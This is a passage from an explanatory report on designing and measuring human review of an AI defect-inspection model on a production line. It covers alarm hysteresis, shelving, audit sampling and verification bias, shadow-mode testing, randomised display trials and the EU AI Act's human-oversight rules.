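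The merged alarm could then switch on and off repeatedly as the count moves between four and five, which alarm engineers call chattering. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses a lower limit to end an alarm than to start it. The alarm might start at five flags and clear only when fewer than two remain in the last ten minutes. The definition of a flood uses limits of ten and five in the same way. If the gap between the limits is too wide, the alarm stays on long after someone has fixed the problem. Hysteresis suits running totals such as this one, but not the score of a single part, since the next part is a different object.

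Sometimes the operator knows why the flags keep coming, as in the earlier example where the plant runs approved parts from a rarely used mould. The standards then allow shelving, which means the operator temporarily suppresses an alarm and it returns automatically, usually after a time limit. A run of 200 such parts takes 48 minutes, so the operator could shelve flags for that product code for an hour. The software should require a reason, keep recording the flags, and at the change of shift show the next operator what is still shelved.

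Shelving flags is risky even when the reason is good. If two of the 200 parts are cracked and the operator checks a random 20 instead of all of them, there is an 81% chance of missing both. Holding the whole run for inspection would be safer. If the mould comes back regularly, the model owner should add its images to the training and calibration sets, so that nobody has to shelve the flags again.

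### When too many cases escalate at once

With the oily lens, if every part on the line passes camera B, red flags arrive at about four a minute and the operator can clear one a minute. A 20-part tray would fill in a little over six minutes, so the plant has to decide beforehand what happens when it is full.

EEMUA lists automatic load shedding among its techniques for alarms. On the inspection line, the software can safely drop duplicate messages, but it should not drop the checks. Raising the threshold until the operator can handle all the flags would drop checks and release unchecked parts when the camera is least reliable.

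A safer rule has two stages. When the tray holds 10 parts, the software calls the shift engineer and a second inspector. When it holds 20, the belt stops, or the gate sends all further parts to a larger holding area. Diverting parts keeps the machines running but postpones the inspections, and one inspector needs more than four hours to check an hour's production of 250 parts. The belt should restart only after someone has fixed the cause and a tray of reference parts has passed the camera without unusual flags.

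Several of the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues kept an older or simpler model ready for emergencies. This works well if a new version of the model is at fault. However, an older model would receive the same oily images and might not flag them. Each spare model also needs maintenance, and frequent false alarms would cause needless switches to a less accurate model.

### Whether to show the model's answer

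Showing reviewers the model's label before they judge an escalated part may save time, and a calibrated AI made people more accurate in the city-photo experiment. But reviewers may adopt the model's mistakes instead of catching them. On hard, corrupted photographs, people did worse when they saw the model's top label.

The decision depends on how many errors the reviewer still catches after seeing the label. Suppose the model is right on 80% of escalated parts, and an unaided reviewer is right on 85%. With the label on the screen, the reviewer wrongly overrules 5% of the model's correct answers and correctly replaces a share c of its wrong ones. Accuracy is then

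0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20c = 0.76 + 0.20c.

This exceeds 85% only if c is above 45%. A reviewer who corrected 30% of the errors would be right on 82% of parts, worse than without the label.

The case for hiding the model's label is stronger when an input is flagged as out-of-distribution, because showing "scratch, 0.98" on a cracked part would encourage the operator to stop inspecting it.

As a compromise, the operator can enter a judgement before seeing the label, so that a disagreement prompts a second look. The entries also provide a record of how accurate the operator is without help. The city-photo experiment used this order but did not compare it with showing the answer from the start, so its benefit is uncertain. Judging first also takes extra time on every part, and a hurried operator may enter anything to see the label. On the invented line, it is a sensible default for red flags. For routine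 reviews, the plant could test both displays, as it would for prediction sets.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal rule on human oversight considered here. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended up to July 2026. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make it possible for the people overseeing it to

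- understand its capacities and limitations, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

In the invented escalation, the plain message helps the operator interpret the output, and the operator can override the model or stop the belt. Awareness of automation bias is harder to design for. *Article 14* sets no limits on alert rates or response times, so a screen with 117 flags a shift could have every required button and still overwhelm the operator. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. On a production line, the plant that uses the system sets the belt speed and the number of reviewers.

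It is also unclear how anyone would prove compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can more easily confirm that a stop button works than that a tired operator would press it.

As of December 2026, *Article 14* does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

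Many inspection systems will fall outside the high-risk rules. Being a safety component is one of the main reasons a system is classed as high-risk, and under the amended Act, AI used solely for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component. The exemption does not cover systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. A model that looks for scratches on shaver housings would probably be exempt, but one that checks brake parts might not be.

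The Omnibus removed most of the Act's direct requirements for AI in machinery and requires the Commission to write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The existing authorities remain in charge of aviation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, seven articles of the civil aviation regulation now require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components. Neither change sets figures for alerts.

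Companies that provide or use AI systems of any risk level must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. For the operator on the inspection line, these measures could include practice with flagged parts and an explanation of why most flags are false.

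## Measuring escalation in production

A plant can run a well-designed escalation route and still not know how many bad parts it ships, because people check only the parts the model escalates. Alstom's tests of its point-machine classifier, described earlier, had the same gap. Experts confirmed all 199 faults the classifier detected, but nobody labelled the movements it treated as normal, so nobody knows how many faults it missed.

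### What escalated cases leave out

In the earlier audit of 2,000 parts, the line accepted 1,630 singletons, 68 of them wrong, and escalated 370 parts whose sets contained both labels. True coverage was 96.6%. If people had checked only the escalated parts, they would have measured 100% coverage, because a set with both labels always contains the correct one. If wrong singletons rose from 68 to 300, true coverage would fall to 85%, but measured coverage would still be 100%.

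The model's accuracy would instead look too low if it were measured only on the escalated parts, because those parts are harder. Suppose the model's top-ranked label is correct for 94% of all 2,000 parts but wrong for 52 of the 370 escalated ones. Its accuracy on the escalated parts alone would be 86%.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the same cancer rates apply to people who weren't biopsied, there are about 67 cancers among all those with abnormal scans and 50 among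 all those with normal scans, so the scan caught only about 57%.

Coverage and workload can both look good while the number of missed cases rises. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied past records of lung cancer patients, about 23% of whom had the event the model was meant to predict. At that rate, a guarantee of 90% coverage over all patients ensures only 56% coverage among those who had the event. When the researchers adjusted the model's scores to the new group of patients, fewer cases needed review because more patients were released without it, including some who went on to have the event.

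### Auditing accepted parts

Operators can estimate the error rate among accepted parts by checking a random sample of them, including those with the highest confidence. If the model is wrong on a share p of accepted parts, the chance that n audited parts contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. An audit of 300 parts that finds no errors therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, when an audit of n parts finds no errors, this upper limit is about 3/n (the rule of three).

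Even a good line will often fail this test. In the earlier audit, 8 of the 1,508 parts accepted as good were defective, or 0.53%. At that rate, about one in five audits of 300 parts would find no errors. One error raises the upper limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

Software should choose the parts, because an inspector may favour the ones that look doubtful. The auditor should also not see the model's label. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) audited 1,000 automatically labelled research papers by giving the human reviewer the source text but not the AI's labels or reasons.

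Auditors also make mistakes, which matter a lot when error rates are low. If the true error rate is 0.5%, an auditor who wrongly rejects one good part in 100 would measure it as 1.5%. A second inspector should therefore check every apparent error. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the two disagreed, the person was wrong nearly half the time.

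The plant can audit some groups more heavily if it knows each part's chance of selection. Suppose ten shifts produce 15,080 parts accepted as good, and 3,000 of them have a confidence just above the cut-off:

| Accepted parts | Share audited | Parts audited | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 near the cut-off | 1 in 10 | 300 | 6 | 60 |
| 12,080 others | 1 in 40 | 302 | 1 | 40 |

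Weighting each of the seven errors by 10 or 40 gives an estimated 100 errors, or 0.66%. Dividing the seven errors by the 602 audited parts would give 1.2%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents difficult parts.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human audits rather than a panel of AI judges whenever the budget allows. The weighted estimate from these audits is right on average, even if the model used to predict errors is wrong, because the evaluator controls how cases are selected for audit.

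Even if the checks had found no errors in the second group, it would be a mistake to stop auditing it. The rule of three would put the upper limit on its error rate at 3/302, or about 1%, which allows for about 120 errors among the 12,080 parts. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses this rule to plan further checks in such groups, because a formula based on an error rate of zero would allocate none.

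### Detecting a rise from 1% to 2%

Suppose the error rate among parts accepted as good has long been 1%, and the plant wants to know if it doubles. An audit of 900 accepted parts would find 9 errors on average at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If the plant raises an alarm at 15 or more errors, it has about a 4% chance of a false alarm and about an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

This assumes the old rate is known. If the plant has to estimate that rate from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs about 1,800 parts for the same chance of detection.

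At 50 audited parts a shift, 900 parts take 18 shifts. If the rate doubled at the start, the line would ship about 270 extra defective parts in that time. Auditing 100 parts a shift would halve the delay but take an inspector 100 minutes. The operator could not add this work without creating a very long review queue, because 370 reviews and 100 audits at a minute each would fill 470 of the 480 minutes in a shift. A second inspector could check the audited parts later, before they ship. Applying the alarm rule after every shift would require bounds that allow for repeated checks, like those of the risk monitor described earlier.

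### Measures for the model and the reviewer together

The following measures describe the whole system, including the reviewer. The example uses the same 2,000 parts, and we assume that the reviewer passes 3 of the 30 defective escalated parts and scraps 17 of the 340 good ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Extra checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of model errors escalated | 52 / (52 + 68) | 43% | Accepted and escalated parts |
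| Share of escalations that were needed | 52 / 370 | 14% | Escalated parts |
| Reviewer accuracy on escalated parts | 350 / 370 | 95% | Escalated parts |
| Time to decision | From photograph to decision | Median 3 minutes | None |
| Final error rate | (68 + 20) / 2,000 | 4.4% | Accepted and escalated parts |
| Cost per part | 1,675 / 2,000 | 0.84 | Accepted and escalated parts |

An escalation counts as needed here if the model's preferred label was wrong. The first two measures, the share of errors that were escalated and the share of escalations that were needed, have to be reported together. A plant could escalate all the model's errors by escalating every part, but then only 6% of its escalations would be needed.

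The median time comes from the queueing formula used earlier. By the same formula, one decision in 20 would take more than 13 minutes, so the plant should report slow decisions as well as typical ones.

The cost includes 740 for the reviews, 700 for the errors among accepted parts and 235 for the reviewer's errors. Suppose that, in its 52 errors on escalated parts, the model had labelled 22 defective parts as good and 30 good parts as defective. Accepting every label would then have cost 1,950, so the reviews saved 275. If the reviewer had missed nine defective parts instead of three, the extra cost of 300 would have exceeded the saving.

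The review count has to include every case that takes a person's time. Li and colleagues count urgent flags as well as ordinary deferrals, because leaving out the flags would understate the workload. OOD flags on the inspection line belong in the count for the same reason.

Predictions that people act on need extra care to evaluate. If a model predicts that a bearing will fail and an engineer replaces it, the failure never happens and the log may record a false alarm. Poursoltan and colleagues describe this effect in hospitals, where a successful intervention can make the model's predictions look less accurate. A maintenance team could examine the removed bearings for wear as well as counting failures.

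### Why agreement is not accuracy

Teams can easily measure how often the reviewer agrees with the model, but high agreement may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking, and a more accurate reviewer can score lower. In the example, the model is right on 318 of the 370 escalated parts. A reviewer who accepts every label agrees with the model 100% of the time and is right on 86% of the parts. A reviewer who is right on 95% of the parts, and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, agrees with the model only 82% of the time.

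Using the reviewer's decisions as true labels makes the problem worse. The model would appear perfect when scored against the first reviewer's decisions, and a new model trained on them would learn the old one's mistakes. Agreement between a model and an independent reviewer is better evidence, but both may miss the same faint dents.

To measure the reviewer's accuracy, the plant needs a second person to check a random sample of escalated parts without seeing the reviewer's or the model's answer. This sample should include parts on which the reviewer and the model agreed.

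### Silent running before launch

In silent running, or shadow mode, the model processes live cases but the people making decisions don't see its outputs. If inspectors still check every part at this stage, the plant gets labels that the model could not influence for parts it would have accepted. Ten shifts would give 20,000 such parts. Engineers can use them to estimate coverage, errors among accepted parts and the number of escalations, although inspectors' mistakes will affect the first two.

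Hospitals use this method, called a silent trial, before letting a model influence care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial that hid the AI's results from radiologists and other clinicians, and whose findings were used to choose settings and prepare a safety case. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review of silent trials in healthcare that found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance.

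Silent running is also a good way to find systematic false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for a software agent that, on its first day, wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as a fault. About ten data sources shared the rating field, so the alarm would have returned every day. Engineers fixed it the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the false alarm rate could still be as high as 11% of days at 95% confidence. A period without alarms also does not show that the monitor would catch a real fault.

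Engineers can replay the recorded cases with different thresholds to count how many cases each threshold would have escalated. Chatrath and colleagues point out that replay is enough only when the human decision comes at the end and does not change what happens next. If an operator responds to a flag by cleaning the lens, all the later images change, so the plant would have to test that policy live or in a simulation.

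A test that hides the outputs from reviewers cannot measure how they will respond to the display, including whether they will keep checking flags and whether they will pay less attention to parts without flags.

### Planting parts with known answers

The plant can test whether people catch errors during normal work by adding parts whose condition it already knows. Putting a cracked part in front of the camera tests the camera, the model, the flag and the operator together, while putting a part directly in the review queue tests only the operator.

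Planting three defective parts in the queue each shift would give 60 results in 20 shifts. If operators missed 6 of them, their estimated miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. The test would also measure how quickly they responded. Staff would have to track every planted part and remove it before shipping.

The result applies only to parts like the planted ones. Engineers may choose cracks that are easier to see than those the model usually misses. Operators may learn to recognise the test parts, or become more alert because defects seem more common. Planting parts also does not measure how many defects normal production contains, so it cannot replace the audit of accepted parts.

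### Comparing displays on a live line

A plant can test a new display during normal production to see whether it improves decisions. The plant randomly chooses which parts, shifts or lines get the new display, and the rest keep the old one.

Random assignment also helps when labels are missing. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates the problem with lending, where a lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer approves the loan. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) presents a method that randomly assigns cases to be decided with or without AI advice and compares the decisions.

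Suppose the plant never examines scrapped parts again, but every defective part that it ships eventually comes back:

| | New display | Old display |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated parts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Parts that operators passed | 900 | 880 |
| Passed parts that proved defective | 10 | 16 |

We don't know how many defective parts each group contained, but random assignment makes the two numbers equal on average, so we can call both D. Operators caught D − 10 defective parts with the new display and D − 16 with the old one, so they caught 6 more with the new display whatever the value of D. They scrapped 110 − D good parts with the new display and 136 − D with the old one, which is 26 fewer with the new display. The new display did better on both counts in this example, although the difference between 10 and 16 missed defects could easily be due to chance.

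D'Amour explains that a trial of this kind can only put limits on how well the model would do alone. If the model would have passed 40 of the 100 parts that operators scrapped with the new display, anywhere from none to all of those 40 could be defective. A factory can narrow the limits by keeping scrapped parts and examining a sample, which a lender cannot do with rejected loans.

Randomising individual parts gives the most precise results, but operators may carry habits from one display to the other. Randomising whole shifts avoids switching displays within a shift but needs many more parts, because decisions from the same shift tend to be similar. The earlier trial design needed about 900 parts with each display, or about five shifts in all at 370 escalations a shift. If 1% of the variation in accuracy lies between shifts, randomising by shift multiplies the number of parts needed by 1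 + 369 × 0.01 = 4.7, and the plant would need 12 shifts with each display.

A plant with several lines could introduce the display on one line at a time, in random order, and compare each line with those still waiting. Comparing only two lines, one with each display, would not separate the effect of the display from other differences between the lines. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest other designs for when randomisation is impossible, such as comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off. Parts with confidences of 0.959 and 0.961 are nearly alike, but only the first goes to the operator. Comparing the final error rates of such parts would measure the effect of review only near the cut-off, and it would require audited labels for the accepted parts.

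### What teams measure and what factories have published

Published work on monitoring mostly concerns the model and its data. Naveed and colleagues' 2025 review of 136 studies found that model performance and data drift were among the properties monitored most often. Nearly half of the studies needed no true labels. Only one study tracked business value or user engagement. The review's list of metrics includes accuracy, response time and model age, but not the share of errors escalated or reviewer accuracy. The studies that relied on experts for labels assumed that the experts were always right.

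Only about 13% of the studies were evaluations in industry. Another 53% used methods such as laboratory experiments and simulations, and 24% proposed a solution with no evaluation beyond a small example. The review left out large language models, and its search ended in early 2025, so practice may have changed since.

Results from live factories are scarce. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* reports that the kitchen-appliance factory described earlier went from three operators to one at its final control station. The defect detector was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false positives on white cooker hoods, where it mistook backlit button icons for defects. The developers accepted this accuracy for the pilot because an operator checks every flagged area. That check catches false positives but not defects the detector fails to flag, and the accuracy figure alone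 does not show how many defects it missed.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives more information about missed faults. It describes robots that solder cables to motors in a working factory and a system that detected 78% of soldering failures. Operators still inspect the finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes, which limits how many faulty ones can build up.

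Outside manufacturing, *SIRF* (2026) describes a content-screening system that has run for several months. The system automatically escalates clear violations, releases clearly acceptable cases and leaves the rest under the existing controls. For compliance reasons, the developers published only relative improvements, without exact thresholds or confidence intervals, so readers cannot calculate the error rate among released cases.

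Most of the more detailed figures on review rates and costs come from offline tests on data with known answers, such as the 15 datasets used by Singh and colleagues and the 750 patient-record audits used by Chatrath and colleagues. Researchers can count every error among accepted cases in these tests, which operators of live systems rarely do, but they represent reviewers with assumptions in a formula instead of observing people at work.
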